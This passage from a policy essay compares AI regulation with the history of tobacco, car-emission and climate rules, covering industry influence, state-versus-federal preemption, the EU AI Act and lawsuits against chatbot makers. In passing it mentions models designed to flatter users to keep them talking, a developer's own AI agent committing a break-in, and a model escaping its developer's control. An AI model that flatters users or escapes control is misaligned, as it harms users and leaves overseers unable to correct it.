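| Marketing | Sales or fundraising staff plan the warnings | Warnings continue after they start to drive away customers and investors |
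| Burden on smaller rivals | Internal estimates of what a rule would cost competitors | The company's proposals exempt small developers |
| Distraction | Lobbyists bring up future risks when legislators propose rules on present harms | The company also supports strict rules on present harms |

Internal papers would be the most informative evidence, as they were for tobacco. Addison Yeaman's 1963 memo is damning because it contradicts what cigarette companies told the public. A memo from an AI developer might instead show an executive who fears the technology, hopes the warnings will attract investors and would be happy to see a rival pay for more audits. Motives can also differ within a company. Altman signed the 2023 letter, while OpenAI's president has since paid for a campaign against strict regulation.

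A developer's motives don't determine whether its warnings are true. Exxon's scientists worked for a company that had strong reasons to play down global warming, but most of their forecasts were accurate. Regulators can ask developers for the test results behind their warnings and have independent researchers repeat the tests.

### Keeping the industry out of the room

Governments have tried to limit the tobacco industry's influence without first determining its motives. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires governments, when they set health policies on tobacco, to "protect these policies from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". The treaty has been in force since 2005 and has more than 180 parties. The United States signed but never ratified it.

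In 2008 the parties adopted guidelines for applying this in practice. Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, for instance to explain a new packaging rule, and should hold those meetings in public where possible. Governments should refuse partnerships with the industry, laws it has drafted, and voluntary codes offered in place of binding rules. They should also prevent conflicts of interest among officials, and apply the same standards to state-owned tobacco companies. Abdalla and Abdalla imagine a health conference full of speakers paid by cigarette companies, and note that policymakers who followed Article 5.3 would not go to those speakers for advice.

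Governments follow the article unevenly. The guidelines are recommendations, and governments face no penalty for ignoring them. The Philippines acted on them in 2010, issuing rules that restricted contact between civil servants and the industry. But China's tobacco regulator also runs the state monopoly that makes the country's cigarettes, and Japan's government owns about a third of Japan Tobacco. Campaigners who publish a regular index of tobacco industry interference have found some in every country they have examined.

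Article 5.3 assumes that the tobacco industry and public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". This is reasonable for cigarettes, because tobacco companies earn more when more people smoke, and smoking kills a large share of smokers. AI developers sell many products that do little harm, and they lose customers when a model misbehaves badly. Their interests conflict with the public's mainly when safety measures slow them down or cost money.

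Health ministries could also manage without the tobacco industry's help, since independent doctors produced the main evidence on smoking. But the companies that build frontier models hold much of the knowledge about them, and few people elsewhere have trained a model of that size. An official who refused to talk to developers would often know less than they do about the danger their models pose.

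Other parts of Article 5.3 would suit AI better. Governments could publish records of every meeting with a developer and stop officials from owning shares in companies they regulate. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of people moving between government and industry, and in four of them officials still held a stake in a company while in office. Governments could also require developers to hand over test results while leaving the drafting of laws to civil servants. That division only works if the civil servants can judge the results, so Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and independent funding for AI research.

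A complete ban on industry drafts would shut out both developers that want stricter rules and those that want weaker ones. Legislators could instead accept drafts from any company and publish each one with its author's name, so that rivals and critics can point out whom each clause would help.

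## Can a state or a single country act first?

Most of the AI safety bills that members of Congress drafted in 2026 would also override state laws. Several states had already regulated frontier developers while Congress debated, much as cities restricted smoking and California restricted car exhaust before the federal government did.

### How companies respond to one strict government

A government that acts alone may drive companies to places with looser rules, which is a form of leakage. But if its market is too large to give up, companies may follow its rules everywhere to avoid making two versions of a product. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect", after the state's car standards.

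Suppose an AI developer earns $500 million a year in a state that begins to require safety tests. The tests cost $40 million per model, however many states the developer sells it in. Leaving the state would save $40 million but lose $500 million, so the developer stays. It also sells the tested model everywhere else, because maintaining a separate untested version would cost another $20 million and save nothing on the tests.

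Suppose the state instead requires a six-month wait before release. If the developer earns $10 billion a year nationwide, waiting everywhere costs it $5 billion, while waiting only in the strict state costs $250 million, so it releases on time in the other states. A criminal in one of those states can then use the new model to attack a hospital in the strict state. A rule that slows releases therefore probably won't spread from one large market the way testing and disclosure rules can.

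It also matters whether a law applies to making a product or to selling it. OpenAI warned in 2024 that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, answered that it covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. A developer could escape such a law only by giving up its customers in California.

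### Cigarette warnings and local smoking bans

After the Surgeon General's 1964 report, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule requiring health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements, and New York passed its own labeling law. Congress displaced both with a labeling act in 1965. The act required one cautious sentence on each pack, barred states and cities from requiring any other health statement on packs, and kept compulsory warnings out of advertisements until 1969. Lawyers call a national rule like this a ceiling because states may not go beyond it, whereas a floor is a minimum that states may exceed.

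There was a reasonable argument for a single national warning label, since cigarette makers might otherwise have had to print different packs for different states. But Congress chose a weak label and barred states from requiring stronger ones.

The act was due to expire, which gave its critics another chance. In 1969 California's senate voted to ban cigarette advertising. That July, the Tobacco Institute's spokesman told senators that the industry would agree to end radio and television advertising by September 1970, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*. Congress then required a stronger warning and banned broadcast advertising from January 1971. It also barred states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds.

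This second ceiling had no expiry date. In 2001 the Supreme Court used it to strike down Massachusetts' ban on outdoor cigarette advertisements near schools. Congress loosened it in 2009, but in 2012 a federal appeals court still relied on it to stop New York City from requiring shops to display graphic health warnings beside their cigarettes. Courts also had to decide which smokers' lawsuits the ceiling blocked.

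Neither federal act covered where people could smoke, so cities were free to regulate that. The industry found city councils hard to influence. Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, said in 1995 that health campaigners were often the neighbors and friends of local politicians, while lobbyists had the advantage in state capitals. Companies therefore supported state laws that set a mild standard for indoor smoking and barred towns from adopting stricter rules. In 1994 Philip Morris paid for a California ballot measure that would have replaced local ordinances with such a law, and about 70% of voters rejected it.

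Where state law allowed it, towns kept passing smoking bans, and restaurant owners elsewhere could see from local sales-tax figures that business generally held up. The number of states with a complete ban on smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars rose from zero at the end of 2000 to 25 at the end of 2010. Between the end of 2004 and the end of 2009, the number of states that barred towns from restricting smoking in workplaces or restaurants fell from 19 to 12.

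A town could ban smoking in restaurants on its own because the ban protected local waiters whatever the next town did. States can similarly protect their residents from some AI harms, for example by regulating how local employers use AI in hiring. They have less control over a dangerous model that somebody uses from another state.

### California's right to set its own car standards

California limited car exhaust from the 1966 model year, before any federal limits applied. When Congress took over the regulation of car emissions in 1967, carmakers wanted a single national standard. Congress barred other states from setting their own standards but exempted California, which had severe smog and an existing program.

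California must ask the federal government for a waiver each time it wants a new standard. The EPA has to grant the waiver unless the state has no compelling need for the standard, its standards are weaker overall than the federal ones, or carmakers would have too little time to comply. In 1977 Congress allowed other states to adopt California's standards if they copied them exactly. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules, and states that want stricter limits don't need their own engineers to write them.

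The EPA has granted California more than 100 waivers, and more than a dozen states have adopted at least some of its standards. In 2009 the Obama administration based a national standard for greenhouse gases from cars on California's, and the carmakers accepted it. California's rules spread both because Congress let other states use them and because the state's market is large.

The arrangement depends on federal permission, which Washington can withdraw. In May 2025 the Senate voted to cancel three of California's waivers, including the one for a rule that would have ended sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities overturn recent agency rules, although the Senate parliamentarian had advised that the act did not cover waivers. President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, and California and ten other states sued the same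 day. The resolutions left the waiver system in the statute, but they bar the EPA from approving substantially the same rules again unless Congress passes a new law.

### State AI laws

No federal statute prevents states from regulating frontier AI, so they don't need a waiver. The Constitution also leaves them considerable room to regulate. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of that pork comes from other states. The table lists the main AI measures and their status in early December 2026.

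| Measure | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Legislature passed it in August 2024 | Governor vetoed it that September |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws | House passed it in May 2025 | Senate removed it in July 2025, by 99 votes to 1 |
| California's SB 53 | Governor signed it in September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| Executive Order 14365 | President signed it in December 2025 | In force |
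| New York's RAISE Act | Governor signed it in December 2025 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Legislature passed it in 2026 | Several federal drafts would override it |
| FRONTIER Act | Two House members introduced it in July 2026 | A sponsor wants to protect stricter state laws |
| Senator Warner's AI safety bill | Warner sought a Senate vote on September 29, 2026 | One senator blocked it |
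| Anthropic's draft bill | Politico published it in October 2026 | Anthropic has promised to revise it |

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computation, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He then requested the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, who recommended that states try new policies while keeping their rules similar enough to limit the burden on developers.

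California enacted SB 53 a year after the veto. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Before signing the RAISE Act, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass all three. Other states have thus begun to copy California on AI although no federal law requires them to, and nothing obliges them to copy it exactly.

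### Federal pressure without a federal law

The proposed ten-year ban would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without putting federal safety rules in their place. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* describes a New York Times essay in which Amodei opposed the ban and asked Congress for disclosure rules instead. After the Senate removed the ban, Republicans looked for another way to pass one, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) notes that they had not published the text when the attempt began. Congress passed the defense bill without preemption.

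The president then acted alone, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. His December 2025 order told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that a federal regulatory scheme overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict, even if Congress never said so. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law. By late November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling on the question.

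But a state can weaken its own law before a court rules on it. Colorado's 2024 act required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring. After the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued, the state replaced the act in May 2026 with one based on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because Governor Jared Polis had publicly expressed reservations when he signed the original.

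A frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, failed in the state Senate after a letter from the Trump administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator and will soon join the Senate. One election is weak evidence about voters nationwide, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't end his career.

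### What the federal bills would do to state laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the leading House bill. Their first version proposed preempting state laws for three years, Roll Call reported in June (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). An expiry date like this can be useful, as it was with cigarette warnings, because it forces Congress to revisit the subject.

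The pair introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI and enforce laws that apply to everyone. On November 19, with Democrats about to take control of the House, Trahan published an outline that would instead set a federal minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stronger ones in place.

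Someone would still have to decide which laws are stronger. If the federal rule required a detailed incident report within ten days and a state required a brief one within two days, a court could reasonably find either rule more protective.

Senate leaders were meanwhile discussing a different bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block some unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The talks had stalled by September 29, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might not introduce a bill before the election.

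On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). A single objection defeats such a request, so the failure doesn't show how the Senate would have voted. Warner has promised to keep trying.

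Anthropic's draft bill caused a bigger argument. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The draft would override state laws in the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act.

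Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the draft bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for safety evaluators or define a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress. This defect is more serious for AI, which changes within months, than it was for cigarettes. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape control.

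Anthropic therefore circulated a bill that would override laws it had helped to pass. A company can consistently oppose a freeze on state laws and accept strong federal rules in their place, but the federal rules in this bill were weak. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Amodei has since said he had not read the text and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

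### The case for one national rule

Complying with many laws costs money even when they all have the same purpose. In Reason, a libertarian magazine, the policy analyst Matthew Mittelsteadt argues that 50 state disclosure laws would be a burden and could make models harder to understand. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, says the leading state proposals go well beyond disclosure and include audits, consumer notices and sometimes criminal penalties.

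The burden of a state law depends on whom it covers. A small company that sells hiring software can't afford lawyers in every state capital, as a frontier developer can, so the cost argument is stronger against broad laws like Colorado's original act than against SB 53.

State laws can differ without conflicting. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York will give them 72 hours, so a developer can comply with both by reporting within 72 hours. The laws would conflict if one state required a developer to publish the results of a biological weapons test and another prohibited publishing them. Congress could settle such a conflict without canceling every stricter state law.

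National security is a better reason for federal control. Testing whether a model can help build a nuclear or biological weapon may require classified information, which state officials rarely have. Klobuchar wants any Senate agreement to make developers work with government experts on testing. States also can't negotiate with China. Another objection to the California effect is democratic, since about eight in nine Americans live outside California and can't vote for its legislature.

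These are good reasons to have a federal law, but they don't require Congress to remove state laws before writing a strong one. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warns against a federal law that requires basic disclosure and prevents states from requiring more. Congress did roughly that with cigarette warnings in 1965. Companies also tend to be clearer about preemption than about what should replace the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework described preemption in far more detail than how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models.

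### When one country acts first

A single country can start a trend, as Australia did with plain cigarette packs. Philip Morris's Asian subsidiary sued Australia under an investment treaty with Hong Kong, and New Zealand postponed its own plain packs while it waited for the result. The lawsuit didn't change the packs in Australia, and a tribunal dismissed it in December 2015. Britain, France and New Zealand had all introduced plain packs by 2018, and more than 20 countries have now adopted them.

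The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European standards through multinational companies the "Brussels effect". She expects it when the market is large, the regulator is capable, and companies can't easily separate their European business from the rest.

The act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since a developer tests and documents a model once, American users probably benefit from some of this work too. The act's effect is hard to judge because several developers had published safety policies before it applied.

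When a rule affects the product itself, companies can withhold or change it only in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama models from European users, citing regulatory uncertainty. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator caused OpenAI to switch off ChatGPT there for about four weeks. OpenAI restored the service with age checks and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training.

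In November 2025, after complaints from companies and the American government, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. The act also does little about models that an American developer uses only internally, because it mostly covers models that companies put on the European market.

The United States has more control over its own companies, but it still has foreign rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes federal legislation to limit the speed of AI development. He rejects a complete pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland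 wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the negotiations fail.

If American developers were nine months ahead and stopped, Chinese developers who kept their pace would catch up in nine months. If the Americans slowed to half speed, catching up would take 18 months. It might take longer, since Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have fewer new ones to copy. A country in the lead can therefore slow down alone for a while, but not for the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary.

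## Could lawsuits do to AI developers what they did to cigarette companies?

A court can make a company pay for harm even if no legislature has regulated its product. Smokers began suing American cigarette companies in 1954, and for four decades they collected nothing. Then the states sued, and within five years the companies had agreed to pay them more than $200 billion.

### Why smokers kept losing

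Someone who sues a company over an injury generally has to prove that the company had a duty to take care and failed to do so, that this failure caused the injury, and that the injury led to losses a court can measure in money.

Causation should have been easy to prove for lung cancer. Smokers in the early cohort studies died of it at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. Of every 10.8 lung cancer deaths among smokers, one would have happened anyway, so smoking caused the other 9.8, or 91%. Courts require only that a cause be more likely than not. Cigarette companies still told juries that a particular smoker's cancer might have come from something else.

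The cigarette companies' best defense was assumption of risk, the rule that a person who knows of a danger and freely accepts it cannot make somebody else pay for the result. The pack warning of 1966 strengthened this defense, as Addison Yeaman had predicted. The companies could therefore argue in court that everybody knew about the danger while telling the public that it was unproven.

Cigarette companies also made lawsuits very expensive. In a 1988 memo, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote that the company won cases by making the other side spend all of its money. By 1994, smokers and their families had filed about 800 claims. Juries sided with them twice, and appeals courts reversed both verdicts.

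### What the Supreme Court decided in 1992

Rose Cipollone of New Jersey started smoking as a teenager in 1942. She sued three cigarette companies in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett's early advertisements had effectively promised that its cigarettes were safe. The jury also found that Liggett should have warned her before 1966. But it held her 80% responsible for her illness, so New Jersey law barred any damages for the failure to warn. An appeals court then threw out the $400,000 award.

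The Supreme Court ruled that the federal labeling laws blocked some of these lawsuits but not others. The 1965 act, which covered only health statements, did not block injury claims. The 1969 act barred any state "requirement or prohibition" based on smoking and health in cigarette advertising. A majority of the justices read "requirement" to include a jury's award, because having to pay for a weak warning pressures a company to strengthen it. Smokers could therefore no longer argue that advertisements after 1969 should have carried better warnings, but they could still sue over lies, broken promises and conspiracy.

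Cipollone's family dropped the case later that year, after their lawyers had spent far more than $400,000 on it.

The wording of a federal AI law could matter just as much. If Congress bars states from imposing "requirements" on AI safety, a developer could argue that the law also blocks some injury suits. Congress can prevent this by stating in the law that people keep their right to sue.

### How the states won

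In May 1994, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the cigarette companies over the state's spending on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Taxpayers had paid to treat sick smokers but, as a group, had not chosen to smoke, so the assumption-of-risk defense didn't apply.

The states could also rely on statistics. Suppose a state spends $50,000 on each of 10,000 smokers with lung cancer, or $500 million in total. If smoking causes 91% of lung cancers among smokers, it accounts for $455 million of the bill, and the state doesn't have to prove which patients would have fallen ill anyway. Florida passed a law in 1994 that allowed this kind of proof and barred the assumption-of-risk defense against the state's claims.

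The companies replied that states had collected cigarette taxes for decades, and that smokers who died early had saved the states money on nursing homes and pensions. Some economists took the argument seriously, but few lawyers would want to present it to a jury.

Papers stolen from Brown & Williamson reached the press in the same month that Moore sued, and they helped the states argue that the companies had lied. Private law firms covered much of the cost in return for a share of any winnings, so the industry could no longer outspend its opponents. In 1996 Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, became the first to settle, reaching agreements with several states. It later admitted that smoking causes cancer and handed over documents. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled in 1997 and 1998 for roughly $40 billion in total. A broader national deal, which included an antitrust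 exemption for the companies, failed in Congress in 1998.

The courts never fully tested the states' theory, because the companies settled first. Union health funds made very similar claims, and federal appeals courts rejected them because the funds' losses were too indirect. The states may have won a settlement partly because so many of them sued at once that losing even a few jury trials could have ruined the companies.

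### The Master Settlement Agreement

In November 1998 the other 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories signed the Master Settlement Agreement with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying for as long as they sell cigarettes. The yearly payment rises with inflation and falls when they sell fewer cigarettes. In return, the states gave up their claims for past and future medical costs, but individual smokers could still sue.

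The companies also agreed to stop advertising with cartoons, billboards and branded clothing, stop paying for appearances in films, and limit their sponsorship of events. They closed the Tobacco Institute and the research council that had grown out of the 1954 committee, and paid for a foundation that campaigns against youth smoking. A legislature might not have been able to impose all of this, because courts can strike down advertising bans on free speech grounds. Companies can still agree by contract to limit their own advertising. AI developers could likewise agree to testing or age checks that Congress has not required.

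The leading companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately after the settlement. That was about a fifth of the price, so at the usual price elasticity of −0.4 it would have cut sales by 7% or 8%. The settlement therefore worked like a cigarette tax, with smokers paying much of its cost.

Companies outside the agreement could have undercut those inside it. To prevent this, states passed laws that made outsiders deposit about as much for every cigarette they sold as the companies in the agreement paid. States would find it harder to collect such deposits from a foreign AI developer whose model anyone can download for free.

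Few states spent much of the settlement money on reducing smoking. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that from 2000 to 2005 states put about 30% of it into health care, 23% into closing budget gaps and only 3.5% into tobacco control. Several states borrowed against future payments, so they came to depend on cigarette sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict. The company warned that it might be unable to make its next settlement payment, and more than 30 states asked the court to reduce the bond. A state that received a share of an AI developer's revenue would have a similar reason to protect that developer.

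### The racketeering judgment

The federal government sued the cigarette companies in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress had written mainly for organized crime. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired for about 50 years to deceive the public about smoking.

Kessler couldn't make the companies give up the $280 billion of past profits the government had asked for, because an appeals court ruled in 2005 that this part of the law allowed only orders that prevent future violations. For the same reason, she declined to make them fund a national program to help smokers quit. She did ban misleading terms such as "light" and "low tar", and she ordered the companies to publish corrections. They fought over the wording for years, and the first corrections appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017.

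The federal government proved that cigarette companies had committed fraud for half a century but got almost no money, while the states collected billions from them without a final judgment. Anyone planning to sue an AI developer needs to check what a court can order under the law in question, as well as whether the developer broke it.

### Why climate lawsuits have gone more slowly

States and cities have tried to repeat the tobacco strategy against oil companies. The Center for Climate Integrity's *Big Oil Immunity Bill Will Be Considered in House Committee Wednesday* lists active cases by 11 states, the District of Columbia and dozens of local governments. The group campaigns for these lawsuits, which mostly accuse the companies of deceiving the public about climate change.

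Climate damages are harder to assign to a company than smoking damages were, because a smoker could name the brands they had smoked for 40 years. Suppose a flood does $100 million of damage to a county, and scientists estimate that warming doubled the chance of such a flood. Warming then accounts for half of the risk, or $50 million of the damage. If one company's fuel produced 2% of the world's past emissions, its share is $1 million. The company would also argue that drivers and power stations burned the fuel, and that the county bought some of it.

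Disputes over federal law have caused further delay. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act had displaced claims against power companies under federal judge-made law, so later plaintiffs sued under state law. Oil companies then spent years trying to move those cases into federal court.

Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor in 2018 over the local effects of global warming, and the case has not yet reached trial. The US Supreme Court heard arguments on October 5, 2026. The companies argued that the Constitution and the Clean Air Act both prevent a state from applying its own law to worldwide emissions (Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*). The Trump administration supported them, although its environmental agency now says it lacks the authority to regulate those emissions. Boulder's lawyer answered that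 the case was about deception rather than pollution.

Justice Elena Kagan asked what constitutional text or precedent supported the companies' broadest argument, and Chief Justice John Roberts noted that people can often sue in their home state over harm that began in another. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" on interstate pollution. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, also found the eight participating justices divided. The ninth, Samuel Alito, owns shares in the oil company ConocoPhillips and recused himself.

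The Supreme Court has yet to rule on Boulder's suit against oil companies. Several justices asked whether the court could hear the case before Colorado's courts had finished with it. If the court decides that it can't, or splits 4 to 4, Boulder can proceed in Colorado, but other cities won't know whether their suits are allowed. A broad ruling could determine the outcome of more than two dozen similar claims, according to Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*.

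Oil companies are also asking legislators for protection. In 2025, 16 Republican attorneys general proposed a "liability shield" modeled on a 2005 law that protects gun manufacturers from many lawsuits. Representative Harriet Hageman and Senator Ted Cruz have since introduced bills to give fossil fuel companies broad immunity, and the House Judiciary Committee scheduled a session on the proposal for September 16 (Gustin, 2026, *Congressional Republicans Aim to Shield Fossil Fuel Companies From Climate Lawsuits*). Some states have passed their own shields.

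A larger bill, on federal energy permitting, may also make oil companies immune to climate suits. Sterling reported this in *Congress, just voted out, clears major hurdle on bill* (2026), but for a little-known outlet, so the claim needs to be checked against the bill's text. The House voted on December 1 to open debate on the bill, which the Senate had already passed, according to Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026).

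If AI developers begin to lose large cases, they could ask Congress for a law shielding them from liability, like the one it passed for gun makers.

### The social media verdicts

For years, American technology companies relied on Section 230, a 1996 law under which websites are generally not liable for what their users post. Lawyers for young social media users got around it by suing over design. They argued that features such as endless scrolling had addicted their clients, regardless of what the posts contained.

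In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury accepted this argument and found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The award was only $6 million, but thousands of other people have made similar claims. A judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported in July that Meta had appealed, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported a few days later that YouTube had too.

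In August, Meta also settled with state attorneys general, about five years after the first large group of injury suits against social media companies. The same sequence took 44 years for cigarette companies.

### The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

A chatbot developer has a weaker claim to Section 230's protection because its own model writes the chatbot's output. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have already rejected this defense for chatbots.

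The first prominent case concerned Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the characters, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others. Because the case settled before trial, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

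By June 2026, OpenAI faced more than 20 pending suits, most of them at an early stage. That month Florida became the first state to sue the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and suicides. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main accusation is false promises of safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of designing models that flatter users and imitate emotion to keep them talking. The eight states have the same lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical.

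These states are mainly suing over what OpenAI told the public, the kind of claim that survived the *Cipollone* ruling. A state that proves deception under a consumer protection law can often collect a penalty for each violation without showing that the deception caused any one person's death. With millions of users in a state, even a small penalty for each would total a large sum.

Private plaintiffs have to prove more. Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, and its partners had filed a dozen suits against OpenAI in California by early October, and the state's courts have combined many of them into one proceeding. The group and its partners filed four more that month, including one that accuses OpenAI of negligence in the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). In a separate case, a mother blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT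 the night of her suicide*).

OpenAI has already used something close to the assumption-of-risk defense. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, sued the company, it argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. The cigarette companies' version worked because most of the plaintiffs were adults who had read a warning on every pack. A jury is less likely to accept this defense against a child, or against someone whose delusions the chatbot encouraged.

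### Which AI harms could a plaintiff prove?

The difficulty depends on the harm.

| Harm | Causation | Duty | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide after long conversations with a chatbot | Disputed, though transcripts help | Strongest for children and known dangers | Provable |
| Injury from wrong medical advice | Often provable from transcripts and medical records | Disputed, since a chatbot isn't a doctor | Provable |
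| Fake sexual picture of a classmate | Clear once investigators identify the tool | Stronger if the company knew of such uses | Real but hard to price |
| Criminal's attack on a hospital with a model's help | Hard, since other tools might have worked | Disputed, since the criminal chose to attack | Provable |
| Break-in by a developer's own AI agent | Provable from the developer's logs | Strong, since the developer ran the agent | Provable but possibly small |
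| Catastrophe caused by a model that nobody controls | Possibly provable afterward | Strong if the developer ignored warnings | More than any company could pay |

Researchers have no figure for chatbots and suicide like the 10.8 for smoking and lung cancer. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 45,000 of 500 million chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A suicide after heavy use is therefore weak evidence by itself that the chatbot contributed. But plaintiffs in these cases usually have a record of the chatbot's exact words, which smokers had no equivalent of, so a jury can read any passage where it explained a method or discouraged the user from telling a parent.

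Harm from medical advice is even easier to trace. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication, and that she died as a result. If she followed the schedule and died of a seizure, causation may be fairly easy to show. It is harder to show that OpenAI owed her a duty of care. Her parents say that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license, but OpenAI could answer that it never offered ChatGPT as a doctor.

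A hospital attacked by a criminal using an AI model is in the weakest position to sue, because it has no contract with the developer and may never learn which model was used. Courts also often hold only the criminal responsible, unless the developer should have foreseen the crime. A developer that has published tests showing its model can break into networks would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen such an attack.

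### Can liability deter a catastrophe?

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, as long as it has the money to pay. A developer with $100 billion of assets can cover a $1 billion accident, so it has to consider the whole cost when it decides how much to spend on safety.

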